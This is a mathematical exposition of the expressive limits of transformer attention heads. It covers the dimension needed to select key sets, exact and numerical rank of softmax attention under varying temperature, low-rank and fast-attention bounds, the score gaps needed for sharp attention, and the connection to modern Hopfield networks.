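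The selected tokens can also receive unequal weights. To put weights p_j on a set of keys and none elsewhere, we multiply the query that selects the set by β and add a fixed vector v for which v · k_j equals log p_j plus the same constant at each selected key. Such a v exists because any d + 1 points on the moment curve are affinely independent. As β grows, the weights on the unselected keys approach zero and those on the selected keys approach p_j. A head with d = 64 can therefore approximate, as closely as we like, any table with at most 32 nonzero weights per row.

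A query can also select many larger sets, though not every set of a given size. By Gale's evenness condition, a query in four dimensions can select tokens 2, 3, 6 and 7 together. The polynomial −(t − 2)(t − 3)(t − 6)(t − 7) is zero at these tokens and negative at every other token. It is positive only between 2 and 3 and between 6 and 7, where there are no tokens. A query cannot select tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of ten in this way.

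### Why 2k dimensions are necessary

However the keys are arranged, a head needs at least 2k dimensions to be able to select every set of k keys. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) prove this for the output layer of language models in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. For attention, their result means that with at least 2k + 2 keys, a head can approach the uniform distribution over every set of k keys if and only if d ≥ 2k. As above, they hold the queries and keys fixed and let β go to infinity.

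The lower bound comes from Radon's theorem, which says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. Let d = 2k − 1 and take any 2k + 1 keys. The smaller of the two groups has at most k members. Suppose a query selects this group, along with keys from outside the 2k + 1 if the group has fewer than k members. The shared point is a weighted average of selected keys and also of unselected keys, so its score is at least the lowest selected score and at most the highest unselected score. At least one unselected key therefore scores at least as high as a selected one.

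This argument does not depend on the selected keys having equal scores, so it requires just as many dimensions when each selected key only has to score higher than every unselected one. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* applies the same theorem to models that compare images with text, where the scores computed from a single image vector must be higher for every object in the picture than for any absent object.

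*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) turns selection into a task for a whole attention head, called sparse averaging. Each token carries a data vector and a list of k positions, and the head must output the average of the data vectors at those positions. If arithmetic is exact, a head whose keys lie on a cyclic polytope can do this to any accuracy with a dimension proportional to k, independent of the number of tokens. The construction adds a constant coordinate to each key so that the query can shift all its scores equally, although such a shift doesn't change the softmax output.

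Sanford and colleagues give a different construction for real computers, which round their numbers. The keys are random vectors whose entries have the same size and differ only in sign. A query can then give each listed key a score of 1 and every other key a score of at most one half, but the dimension has to grow in proportion to k log n. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), which studies search engines that compare a query vector with document vectors, explains why the dimension must grow at least somewhat with n if there must be a fixed gap between the scores of selected and unselected items. Queries for different sets must lie a certain distance apart, and a ball in few dimensions has room for only a limited number of them.

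Sanford and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the dimension when numbers are rounded. Their proof gives one person the list and another the data vectors. The two could use the head's output to determine whether two k-bit strings have a 1 in the same place, which requires about k bits of communication by any method. Only the query has to pass between them, so if it has d entries of p bits each, dp must be at least proportional to k.

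### Reproducing given weights exactly

So far the head has only had to approach a pattern in which most weights are zero. Suppose instead that we are given a table A with all entries positive and rows that sum to one, and that the head must produce exactly these weights. Softmax returns A when, within each row, the exponentiated scores are proportional to the entries of A:

S_ij = log A_ij + c_i

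The shifts c_i can be any numbers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of an image model, uses this step to show that a head able to produce any row of scores can output any positively weighted average of its value vectors. When the head dimension is d, the scores must also factor into queries and keys of length d. A head can therefore produce A if and only if adding some shift c_i to each row i of log A gives a matrix of rank at most d.

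Subtracting the last entry of each row of log A from the whole row gives the table of log-ratios log(A_ij / A_in), and no other choice of row shifts gives a lower rank. This is because subtracting the last column of any shifted table from every column cancels the shifts, leaving the same log-ratios, and never raises the rank. The smallest head dimension that can produce A is therefore the rank of the log-ratio table. Its last column is zero, so n − 1 dimensions are enough for every positive A.

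*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves a related theorem about a head whose dimension d equals the length of the token vectors. If d ≥ n and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for every positive A there are weight matrices W_Q and W_K that produce it. Because the token vectors are independent, a matrix can send each one to any chosen query or key, so the scores can be any n-by-n table, including log A. The proof allows arbitrary shifts but doesn't use them to reduce the required dimension. If we choose the head dimension separately from the length of the token vectors, n − 1 is enough.

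The theorem also has a negative half: if d < n, there are token vectors and a table A that no weight matrices can produce. The published proof of this half consists of one example, with d = 1 and n = 2. The two token vectors are the numbers 1 and 0, and the target weights (written here with one row per query) are

```
0.50  0.50
0.75  0.25
```

The token with vector 0 has a query of 0 whatever the weight matrices are, so its row is always (0.50, 0.50) and the head cannot produce the target's second row. This failure comes from giving the second token the vector 0, not from the low rank of the scores. The target's log-ratios, (0, 0) and (log 3, 0), form a table of rank one, so one dimension is enough to produce these attention weights. If we swap the token vectors, so that the first is 0 and the second is 1, and set the product of W_Q and W_K to −log 3, the second token's scores are 0 and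 −log 3. Their exponentials are 1 and 1/3, which normalize to exactly 0.75 and 0.25.

The example therefore proves the statement as written, which needs only one bad input, but it shows little about what rank prevents. The log-ratios give a stronger result: if the head dimension is n − 2 or less, almost no positive table can be reproduced exactly, whatever the token vectors. Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended setting the head dimension to the sequence length, which is only one more than is needed to reproduce arbitrary weights exactly.

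### Why any selection is possible but most tables are not

The earlier count of free parameters for a score matrix applies to the weights with little change. For 1,024 tokens, A has 1,047,552 free weights, since the last one in each row follows from the others. A head with d = 64 can supply at most 64 × (1,024 + 1,023 − 64) = 126,912 free parameters, the number in a log-ratio table of rank 64. The reachable tables therefore form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all tables, and a table drawn at random from that space has probability zero of being reachable. A causal mask reduces the number of free weights to 523,776, still about four times what the scores can supply.

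This is consistent with the circle example, where two dimensions are enough to select any key in any row. The tables that put all of each row's weight on one key are isolated corners of the space of tables. A lower-dimensional surface can pass arbitrarily close to every corner and still miss almost all the other tables.

In the previous-token pattern, for example, each of 1,024 tokens must give 99% of its attention to its predecessor, except the first, which attends to itself. If the remaining 1% has to be spread evenly over the other 1,023 tokens, the log-ratio table has rank 1,023, so the head needs 1,023 dimensions. If the last 1% or less can go anywhere, two dimensions are enough. The absolute differences between any two attention tables that meet this looser requirement add up to at most 0.02 in each row. With value vectors of length at most one, the head's outputs differ by at most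 0.02, so almost all of the extra dimensions would go into arranging weights that hardly affect the output.

Tables with a few nonzero weights per row also fit within the count. If each row has nonzero weights for 32 tokens, in any proportions, then 31 of those weights are free. The table has 31,744 free weights in total, well below 126,912.

The leftover weights stop being a detail when a head has to divide its attention among hundreds of tokens. For any fixed arrangement of n keys in d dimensions, the number of sets that queries can separate from the rest is at most

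2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

Sanford and colleagues use a count of this kind to show that, even with exact arithmetic, sparse averaging needs a dimension nearly proportional to k when the keys depend only on position. For n = 1,024 and d = 64, the formula gives about 2^342 selectable sets out of 2^1,024 sets of keys. A 64-dimensional head can pick out any 32 tokens but only a tiny fraction of the sets of 512, and increasing the size of the scores does not change this.

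## How temperature sets the number of significant directions

Exponentiation gives the attention matrix A full exact rank for almost any queries and keys, however small the scores, so exact rank doesn't show the effect of the inverse temperature β. The singular values do depend on β, and they determine how many directions contribute noticeably to A. This number can rise or fall as attention sharpens. We assume for now that there is no causal mask.

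### From uniform weights to selection

At β = 0 every weight is 1/n, so A has rank one. For small β, we can expand softmax in powers of β. Let c_ij be the score S_ij minus the average score in row i, and let v_i be the average of c_ij² over that row. Then

A_ij = (1/n) [1 + β c_ij + (β²/2)(c_ij² − v_i) + …]

The first term is the uniform table, and the second is the row-centred score matrix, which has rank at most d. To first order in β, A therefore has rank at most d + 1. The quadratic term can add d(d+1)/2 further directions, or 2,080 for d = 64, but their strength is proportional to β². Higher powers of β add more directions, which are weaker. The exact rank jumps as soon as β is nonzero, while the numerical rank stays at d + 1 or less until β is large enough for the quadratic term to exceed the tolerance.

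If each row has a single largest score, then as β goes to infinity, rows with their largest score at the same key become identical, and the rank of the limit is the number of distinct keys where the largest scores occur. In Wong's construction and a similar one in *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), each token's largest score is with itself, so the limit has full rank. If every token's largest score is with the same key, the limit has rank one.

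The numerical rank can rise and fall even in a head with two tokens and d = 1. If the queries are 1 and 2 and the keys are 0 and 1, the scores are (0, 1) for the first token and (0, 2) for the second, so the second key scores higher for both.

| β | Weights of token 1 | Weights of token 2 | Second singular value / largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.450, 0.550 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.119, 0.881 | 0.108 |
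| 5 | 0.007, 0.993 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.003 |

The exact rank is 2 at all three temperatures. The numerical rank at a 5% threshold is 1, then 2, then 1 again, because the two rows differ most at moderate β.

Sharpening can also remove directions when different tokens have different highest-scoring keys. If the highest-scoring key for each of 1,024 tokens is chosen independently and uniformly at random from 1,024 keys, about 647 distinct keys are chosen on average. The limiting table then has a rank of about 647, even if A has rank 1,024 at every finite β above zero.

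Wong instead removes small contributions by ignoring all weights below a threshold τ. As τ rises, the rank of the remaining table falls towards the rank of the scores, and drops below it if τ is too large.

### Keys on a circle

For one arrangement of keys we can calculate all the singular values. Place n keys at equal distances around a circle of radius one and let each token's query equal its own key. The scores, cos(2π(i−j)/n), form a matrix of rank two. Their exponentials depend only on the distance i − j around the circle, so exp[βS] is a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the previous one moved one place to the right. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves. The wave that completes k cycles around the circle has the eigenvalue

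λ_k = Σ exp(β cos(2πm/n)) cos(2πkm/n), summed over m = 0, …, n−1

To see that all these sums are positive, we use a standard expansion of the exponential into waves:

exp(β cos θ) = I₀(β) + 2 I₁(β) cos θ + 2 I₂(β) cos 2θ + …

The coefficients are modified Bessel functions,

I_k(β) = Σ (β/2)^(k+2m) / (m! (k+m)!), summed over m = 0, 1, 2, …

and every term in this series is positive for β > 0. Substituting the expansion gives

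λ_k = n [I_k(β) + I_(n−k)(β) + I_(n+k)(β) + I_(2n−k)(β) + …]

All eigenvalues are therefore positive, and the matrix has full rank for every β > 0. Each row sums to λ₀, so softmax divides the whole matrix by λ₀. Because A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, its singular values are the ratios λ_k/λ₀. For example, when n = 8 and β = 1, I₀ is 1.266 and I₁ is 0.565, so λ₁/λ₀ is 0.446 (the other terms are negligible). The wave with one cycle exists as a sine and as a cosine, so this singular value occurs twice.

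| β | Weight on own key | k = 0 | k = 1 (twice) | k = 2 (twice) | k = 3 (twice) | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| 1 | 0.268 | 1 | 0.446 | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 1 | 0.899 | 0.668 | 0.456 | 0.373 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

At β = 0.1 the matrix is close to the first-order form, with one singular value of 1, two of about β/2 and the rest much smaller. At β = 20 it is almost the identity.

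The same numbers apply to the previous-token head built earlier from keys on a circle, because replacing each query with the key before it only reorders the rows of A. Reordering rows leaves the singular values unchanged.

For a long input, the number of significant directions grows in proportion to √β. When β is large and k is much smaller than β, I_k(β)/I₀(β) is approximately exp(−k²/(2β)), which exceeds a threshold τ when k is less than √(2β ln(1/τ)). Each nonzero k contributes a sine and a cosine, so the numerical rank is about twice this limit, or 6.1√β at a threshold of 1%. With 1,024 keys, the numerical rank is 7 at β = 1, 61 at β = 100 and 607 at β = 10,000, and it reaches 1,024 at a β of about 25,000. The effective rank at 90% is smaller, at about 2.3√β.

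On the circle, the number of significant directions grows in proportion to √β because each token's attention narrows as β rises. Near its peak, exp(β cos θ) falls off like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√β radians. About 2π√β such widths fit around the circle, and two rows of A differ substantially only if their peaks are at least about one width apart. On a sphere in three dimensions, each query attends to a region with area proportional to 1/β, so the number grows in proportion to β. With many evenly spread keys, there are about 900 significant directions at β = 100, compared with 61 on the circle.

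When β is small, finite precision limits how many singular values a computer can detect. Standard double-precision arithmetic can distinguish numbers that differ by about two parts in 10¹⁶. At β = 0.1, only 17 of the 1,024 singular values on the circle exceed that fraction of the largest. The other 1,007 are also positive, but a computer would have difficulty detecting them.

### A limit on rank when scores are small

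For keys that do not lie on a circle, we can bound the numerical rank by cutting off the exponential series. Let B be the largest absolute value of any score after multiplication by β, and let P_k(s) = 1 + s + … + s^k/k!. By Taylor's theorem, P_k(s) differs from exp(s) by at most a fraction

δ = e^B · B^(k+1) / (k+1)!

of exp(s), for every s between −B and B. The polynomial bound proved earlier limits the rank of P_k[βS] to C(d+k, k). Dividing both tables by the row sums of exp[βS] changes neither this rank nor the relative error. Every attention matrix with such scores is therefore within a fraction δ, weight by weight, of a table with rank at most C(d+k, k).

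It follows that the absolute differences in each row add up to at most δ. It also follows that, after the first C(d+k, k) singular values of A, none exceeds δ times the largest. C(d+k, k) is thus an upper bound on the numerical rank of A at threshold δ. For d = 64 and an error of 1%, the bound gives

| Degree k | Limit on rank | Largest score allowed | Largest ratio of two weights in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
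| 1 | 65 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2,145 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 47,905 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

With 1,024 tokens, only the first row of the table is useful, so the bound gives no useful limit once some scores exceed 0.13. At that threshold, the largest weight a token gives any key is still at most 1.3 times the smallest. With 131,072 tokens, degree three still gives a limit below n, but only if each token's weights are within a factor of 3.3 of one another. Subtracting a constant from every score in a row or column of the score matrix can reduce B without changing the ranks or relative errors, so only the interaction between queries and keys has to be small.

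This is an upper bound, and the numerical rank may be far lower. On the circle at β = 1, an error below 1% requires degree five, which allows a rank of up to 21, but the numerical rank at 1% is 7.

### Approximation entry by entry

A different argument gives a limit that does not depend on the head dimension. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, starts from the same truncated series. The m-th entrywise power of S is a table of dot products between vectors with d^m entries. A random projection can shorten these vectors to

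r = ⌈9 ln(3n²) / ε²⌉

entries while changing every dot product by at most ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. Doing this for the powers 1 to t − 1 gives a table of rank at most 1 + (t−1)r. If R is the greatest length of any query or key (with β absorbed into them), each entry of this table differs from the corresponding exponential by at most

e^(R²) R^(2t) / t! + ε (e^(R²) − 1)

The first term comes from cutting off the series and the second from the projections. Both terms grow exponentially with R², the largest score the bound permits. For fixed R, an error of order ε requires a rank of order log(n) · log(1/ε)/ε². An earlier bound, based on random features, grew with the head dimension instead of with log n.

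The logarithm grows slowly, but it multiplies a large constant. Budzinskiy calculates that even for plain dot products, with ε = 0.1, r is less than n only once n reaches 18,964. For 100,000 vectors r is 21,713, and for ten million it is 30,002. The limit for the exponential is several times as large. With R = 1 and t = 5, it falls below n at about 86,000 tokens, and the permitted error is 0.19 for entries that range from 0.37 to 2.72.

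Budzinskiy proves a stronger theorem for Gaussian functions of distance, which matters here because

exp(q · k) = exp(|q|²/2) · exp(|k|²/2) · exp(−|q − k|²/2)

The first factor disappears when softmax normalizes the row, and so does the second if all keys have the same length. A rank of r is enough to approximate the third factor to within ε in every entry, however far apart the vectors lie. If queries equal keys and all keys are far apart, the Gaussian table is nearly the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal. Even then, for ten million tokens, the theorem gives an approximation of rank 30,002 that is within 0.1 of every entry.

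This approximation would be of little use in an attention head, because an error of 0.1 in each of ten million weights could add up to a million in a row whose correct weights sum to one. If we instead require the errors in each row to total less than one, the previous-token pattern has no low-rank approximation. By the earlier diagonal dominance argument, any table that close to the pattern has rank at least n − 1. A sharp attention pattern can therefore have a low-rank approximation with a small error in every entry, but this does not guarantee a low-rank approximation of the head's output.

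### When low rank makes attention fast

Computing A takes time proportional to n², which is slow for long inputs. If A were close to U₁U₂ᵀ, where U₁ and U₂ have n rows and only r columns, one could multiply U₂ᵀ by the values and then U₁ by the result, in time proportional to nr. One could calculate the row sums the same way, without writing out A.

Alman and Song (2023) determined in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* how large the scores can be for this to work. They assume a head dimension d of at most order log n and divide dot products by d instead of √d, so no score exceeds B² in size if no query or key entry exceeds B. They replace the exponential with a polynomial of lower degree than the Taylor series needs for the same accuracy. When B grows more slowly than √(log n), the resulting rank grows more slowly than any power of n. Their algorithm then runs in almost linear time,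 with an error smaller than any chosen power of 1/n.

When B is of order √(log n), fast computation is impossible in the worst case if the strong exponential time hypothesis holds. This hypothesis is the standard conjecture that, roughly, no method of testing whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every assignment of its variables. Alman and Song show that a much faster algorithm for attention would find approximate nearest neighbours among n vectors much faster than the hypothesis allows, because the largest attention weights identify the nearest vectors.

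A score of log n has an exponential of n, so one key with that score gets as much weight as n keys with scores of zero combined. If all scores are much smaller than log n, no weight can be much larger than 1/n (up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of n), so every token must spread its attention over a great many others. The polynomial method is provably fast only in this regime, which excludes heads that concentrate on a few tokens of a long input.

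A table with high rank can still be quick to apply. A previous-token head has almost full rank, but a program can compute its output by moving each value vector to the next position. *Conv-Basis* (2024) generalizes this by writing a masked attention table as a sum of k convolutions, which are tables whose entries depend only on the distance between tokens. Fast Fourier transforms can then apply the attention table in time proportional to knd log n. *Conv-Basis* also points out that Alman and Song's algorithm does not cover causal masks. The hardness result concerns worst-case inputs, so a structured attention pattern can be easy to compute at any temperature.

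The asymptotic result is also far from practical sizes. For a polynomial of degree g, Alman and Song bound the rank by C(2(g+d), 2g). With d = 64 and g = 2, this is about 12 million, while the sharper count gives 2,145. *Poly-attention* (2026) lists extensions of the method to RoPE and tensor attention, and applies it to attention that scores three tokens at a time, again for bounded entries. But *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, says the bounded-entry assumption rarely holds in practice.

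### Random queries and keys

The bounds so far apply to every possible set of queries and keys. Random matrix theory describes the typical case, which is also the state of a head before training, when its weight matrices are random.

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, analysed such a head for perpendicular unit token vectors. As n grows at a fixed temperature, the largest singular value of A tends to 1, while the second shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The largest singular value corresponds to the uniform attention matrix, in which every token attends equally to all others. *Mind the Gap* notes that A almost surely has full rank, but describes it as effectively rank-one for long inputs.

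Their proof treats the n² scores as independent random numbers. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, show that this is not correct, because scores in the same row share a query and scores in the same column share a key. Independent scores would also almost surely have rank n, whereas real ones have rank at most d. Hayase and colleagues prove that, once the uniform table has been subtracted from A, the remaining singular values have the same limiting distribution as those of

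(1/n) [βS + √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²) · W]

when n and d grow in proportion. Here S includes the division by √d, so that a typical score has variance 1, and W is a table of independent normal random numbers that has nothing to do with the queries and keys. Exponentiating the scores therefore has the same effect on these singular values as adding full-rank noise to them.

The formula gives how much of A lies outside the low-rank part at each temperature. Without the uniform table, the squared entries add up to about e^(β²) − 1. The scores contribute β² of this, and the noise contributes the rest.

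| β | Share from scores (rank at most d) | Share from noise (full rank) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 7% | 93% |

β = 1 corresponds to the original transformer's scaling if the entries of queries and keys have variance 1. At that temperature, the exponential's full-rank contribution is already almost as large as that of the scores, but it is spread over many more directions. For n = 1,024 and d = 64, the 64 directions from the scores have a typical strength of β/√d = 0.125, while those from the noise have a typical strength of 0.026 and none much above 0.05. A threshold of 6% of the largest singular value would therefore give a numerical rank of about 65, and a threshold of 1% would count roughly three quarters of all 1,024 directions.

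A limiting distribution does not rule out a few exceptionally large singular values. Jerschow (2026), in *Bulk-edge sticking beyond the Perron mode in Gaussian softmax attention*, proves that in this model there is only one, the singular value near 1. The second, third and every later one of fixed rank order tend to the upper edge of the distribution. To calculate this edge, let ρ = n/d and κ = (e^(β²) − 1 − β²)/β², and find the root η between 0 and 1/√ρ of

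2ρ²η³ + 3ρη² + (κ + 1 − ρ)η − 1 = 0

Then n times the square of the second singular value tends to

β² [1 + (κ + 1 + ρ)η + ρη²]² / (η(1 + ρη))

For β = 1 and ρ = 16, η is 0.159 and the limit is 31.6, which gives a second singular value of 0.18 at n = 1,024. If the scores were independent, it would be 0.08. The two values agree only when d is much larger than n. A small head dimension concentrates the scores' contribution in fewer, stronger directions, so the gap between the two largest singular values is narrower than it would be with independent scores.

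The resulting loss of rank looks more or less severe depending on the measure. Nait Saada and colleagues use the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. They prove that it tends to 1 for the matrix XXᵀ, where X contains the head's outputs. The singular values of XXᵀ are already the squares of those of X, and the stable rank squares them again, so small ones contribute very little. The stable rank of A itself tends to 2.7 at β = 1 and to 55 at β = 2, because the squared entries of A add up to about e^(β²).

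Nait Saada and colleagues also found the gap in experiments on untrained models, even when the token vectors were not perpendicular. They fed real sentences to a randomly initialized RoBERTa, a text model with 768-dimensional token vectors, and tested TinyBERT encoders, whose token vectors have 312 dimensions, on inputs of more than 312 tokens. In deeper layers, with 200 tokens, they saw several additional large eigenvalues. This is consistent with Jerschow's theorem, which assumes perpendicular token vectors, because tokens in deeper layers have mixed and become more alike. Subtracting 1/n from every weight removes the largest singular value and, in their theory, makes the stable rank of XXᵀ grow in proportion to n.

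All these limits hold β fixed while the input gets longer. Hayase and colleagues suggest, without proof, that their linear description may fail once β is of order √(log n). The largest of n normally distributed scores is about √(2 ln n), so when β is of that order, a single exponential can be comparable to the sum of all the others. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) lists earlier proposals in which β grows as √(log n), log n or (log n)². The scale depends on the assumptions about the scores. For example, if every token's best score exceeds the rest by the same fixed amount at all input lengths, the exponential of β times that amount has to grow as fast as n, so β must grow as log n.

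## How large the scores must be for sharp attention

A head whose keys lie on a circle can select any token using only two dimensions, provided the scores can be arbitrarily large. In a real head, the lengths of the queries and keys limit the scores, as does numerical precision. How large the scores must be depends on the number of competing tokens and how the keys are arranged.

### The gap inequality

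Suppose the target key's score, after multiplication by β, exceeds every other score in its row by at least γ. If we divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's exponential, the top becomes 1. The bottom becomes 1 plus one term for each of the n − 1 competitors, and none of these terms exceeds e^(−γ). The target's weight is therefore at least

1 / (1 + (n−1) e^(−γ))

To guarantee a weight of w, the score gap has to be

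γ = ln(n−1) + ln(w/(1−w))

For 1,024 tokens and a weight of 0.99, the required gap is 6.93 + 4.60, or about 11.5. The target's exponential is then about 101,000 times each competitor's. A gap of 6.9 guarantees half of the attention. Doubling the length of the input adds only 0.69 to the required gap, so 131,072 tokens require a gap of 16.4 for a weight of 0.99. Under a causal mask, early tokens have fewer competitors, so the tenth token requires a gap of only 6.8 for the same weight.

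Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues give a bound in the other direction in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2025). If δ is the spread of a row, the difference between its highest and lowest scores, then no weight in the row can exceed e^δ/n. Keeping the target's own term separate, as above, tightens this slightly to 1/(1 + (n−1)e^(−δ)). With 1,024 tokens, a lead of 11.5 over every competitor is therefore enough to give the target a weight of 0.99, and the row's spread must be at least 11.5 for any token to reach that weight.

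### Keys on a circle and keys in random directions

If 1,024 unit-length keys are spaced evenly around a circle and each query equals its target key, the target's score is β and its two neighbours each score β cos(2π/1024). The difference is 0.0000188β, so the gap inequality gives a β of about 612,000. This is much larger than necessary, because the inequality assumes that every competitor is as close as the nearest one, while most keys on a circle are much farther away. At a target weight of 0.99, only the two neighbours matter, so we need 2e^(−0.0000188β) = 1/99, which gives β ≈ 281,000. The required β grows as n² because 1 − cos(2π/n) is about 2π²/n².

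A β of 25,000 was enough for full numerical rank at a 1% threshold, but it gives each target only 39% of its row's attention.

Now draw the 1,024 keys in random directions in 64 dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so a typical competitor scores about β less than the target. Some competitors come closer, and averaging over them multiplies their total weight by about e^(β²/128). A typical row reaches a weight of 0.99 when

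β − β²/128 ≈ 11.5

or at a β of about 13. The same calculation for other dimensions and lengths gives

| Arrangement of unit-length keys | β for 1,024 tokens | β for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 281,000 | 4.6 billion |
| Random directions, d = 32 | 15 | 24 |
| Random directions, d = 64 | 13 | 19 |
| Random directions, d = 128 | 12 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any arrangement | 11.5 | 16.4 |

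The last row applies to a head in which every key k_j is the target of some query q_j, and all keys and queries have unit length. Let k̄ be the average key. The lead of k_j, averaged over its competitors, is β · n/(n−1) times q_j · (k_j − k̄), and the average of |k_j − k̄| over all keys is at most one. The average lead over all rows and competitors is therefore at most βn/(n−1). Because the exponential is convex, uneven leads with the same average give the competitors more total weight, so β cannot be much smaller than γ. Keys that are all equally far apart reach this limit, but 1,024 of them need 1,023 dimensions. Random keys in 64 dimensions come within about 11% of it.

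The worst row is only slightly worse than a typical one. Among the 523,776 pairs formed by 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a dot product of about 0.54. One competitor at 0.54 takes about 0.25% of the attention when β is 13, and raising β to 14 brings every row above 0.99 in nearly every draw. The gap inequality would require a β of 25 to cover every row, because it again treats all competitors as being as close as the closest one.

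A head with d = 64 divides dot products by 8, so β is the query length times the key length, divided by 8. If all entries have variance 1, both vectors have length 8 and β is 8, which gives a typical target among random keys 64% of the attention. A β of 13 requires lengths of about 10.2, and the circle would require lengths of about 1,500.

Finite precision makes the circle even less practical. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent near 281,000 are 2,048 apart. That is too coarse to reliably separate the target's score from its neighbours' scores, which are only 5.3 lower. Computing the scores in 32 bits would separate them, but rounding the stored keys to bfloat16 could still move the scores by hundreds. For scores near 13, bfloat16 is accurate to within about 0.03, which is enough.

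Increasing β cannot break a tie for the highest score, and such ties occur in real heads. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* found them in 7% to 9% of the attention rows it sampled from Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, and in 3% to 6% of those from a model with 124 million parameters.

### Why logarithmically many dimensions are enough

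At most 64 nonzero vectors in 64 dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The chance that two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product above ε is at most e^(−dε²/2). A set of n vectors has fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if d is at least about 4 ln(n)/ε², there is some set in which no pair has a dot product above ε. For a given ε, the number of nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore grow exponentially with d.

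The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma generalizes this from perpendicular vectors to any set of n points. A random projection to a dimension of order log(n)/ε² changes every distance between them by at most a fraction ε. Budzinskiy's low-rank approximations relied on the lemma's version for dot products.

If every dot product between different keys is below ε, the target's score exceeds every other score by at least β(1 − ε), so a β of γ/(1 − ε) is enough. For fixed ε, d and β need to grow only in proportion to log n.

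Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, extended this idea to rows with several targets. They also required one fixed pair of weight matrices W_Q and W_K to serve for every pattern, so that only the input changes. Their theorem covers any attention table that meets two conditions:

- No row or column has more than k nonzero weights.
- Within a row, the largest nonzero weight is at most r times the smallest.

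For every such table there is an input that makes the head approximate it, if d is even and at least

32 k² · max(ln r − ln ε₁ + ε₂, 1)² · (2 ln n + ln(n−1) + ln 2) / ε₂²

where ε₁ is below 1 and ε₂ below √2. The token vectors need at least d entries and may have at most 2n. With everything except n fixed, this dimension grows as log n. The result also holds with a causal mask, for tables that are zero above the diagonal.

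To prove the theorem, Likhosherstov and colleagues start with a table of desired scores, with 0 for each unwanted key and a positive number of at least ε₂ − ln ε₁ for each wanted one. They factor this table into long queries and keys, then shorten both with the same random projection, redrawing it until every difference between scores in a row is within ε₂ of its desired value. Each token vector stores its query in one half and its key in the other. The fixed weight matrices only extract these halves, so the input determines the attention pattern. The theorem doesn't cover how earlier layers would produce such inputs.

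The approximation requires each unwanted key to get less than ε₁ times the weight of each wanted key in its row, and the ratios between wanted keys to be correct to within a factor of e^(ε₂). A fixed ε₁ does not limit the total weight of the unwanted keys, which grows with their number. In one simulation, with 512 tokens, one target per row and ε₁ = 0.15, a head dimension of 300 was enough. However, the target's score was intended to exceed the others by only 3.3, which would give the target about 5% of the attention.

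Guaranteeing a weight of 0.99 among 1,024 tokens requires ε₁ = 1/(99 × 1,023), so −ln ε₁ is again 11.5. The formula then gives about 57,600 dimensions, more than the theorem permits for this length. If ε₁ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, this number grows as (log n)³, because the formula holds the error in each score difference fixed while the scores grow.

A single target doesn't require such precise scores. Its score only has to stay well above the others, as it does with random keys, so d of order log n is still enough. For an even average over k tokens, the random keys of Sanford and colleagues need d of order k log n, and a β of order log n then makes the total weight of the other tokens small.

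The simulations support logarithmic growth for fixed ratios. Likhosherstov and colleagues searched for the smallest workable d at lengths from 512 to 3,072 tokens, with one or two nonzero weights per row. In all twelve settings, the smallest d fitted a logarithmic curve and grew more slowly than the value given by the formula. For 512 tokens and ε₁ = 0.15, the formula gives about 3,400 dimensions, but 300 were enough in the simulation.

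### Storage in modern Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network stores patterns and recovers one of them from an incomplete or noisy version. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that a continuous version performs the same calculation as attention. It compares a query ξ with each stored pattern x_i, applies softmax to the scores β x_i · ξ, and replaces the query with the weighted average of the patterns, which serve as both keys and values.

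Such a memory can hold more patterns when it favours the best match more strongly. Ramsauer and colleagues report that the classical network, whose energy squares the dot products, stores about 0.138d random patterns if small errors are allowed. Raising the dot products to the power m instead gives a capacity proportional to d^(m−1). Taking their exponential gives 2^(d/2) for patterns whose entries take only two values.

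For random patterns on a sphere, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − p the network stores at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on β, the length of the patterns, p and d. A pattern counts as stored if all queries in a ball around it converge to a single point in that ball, and the balls of different patterns do not overlap.

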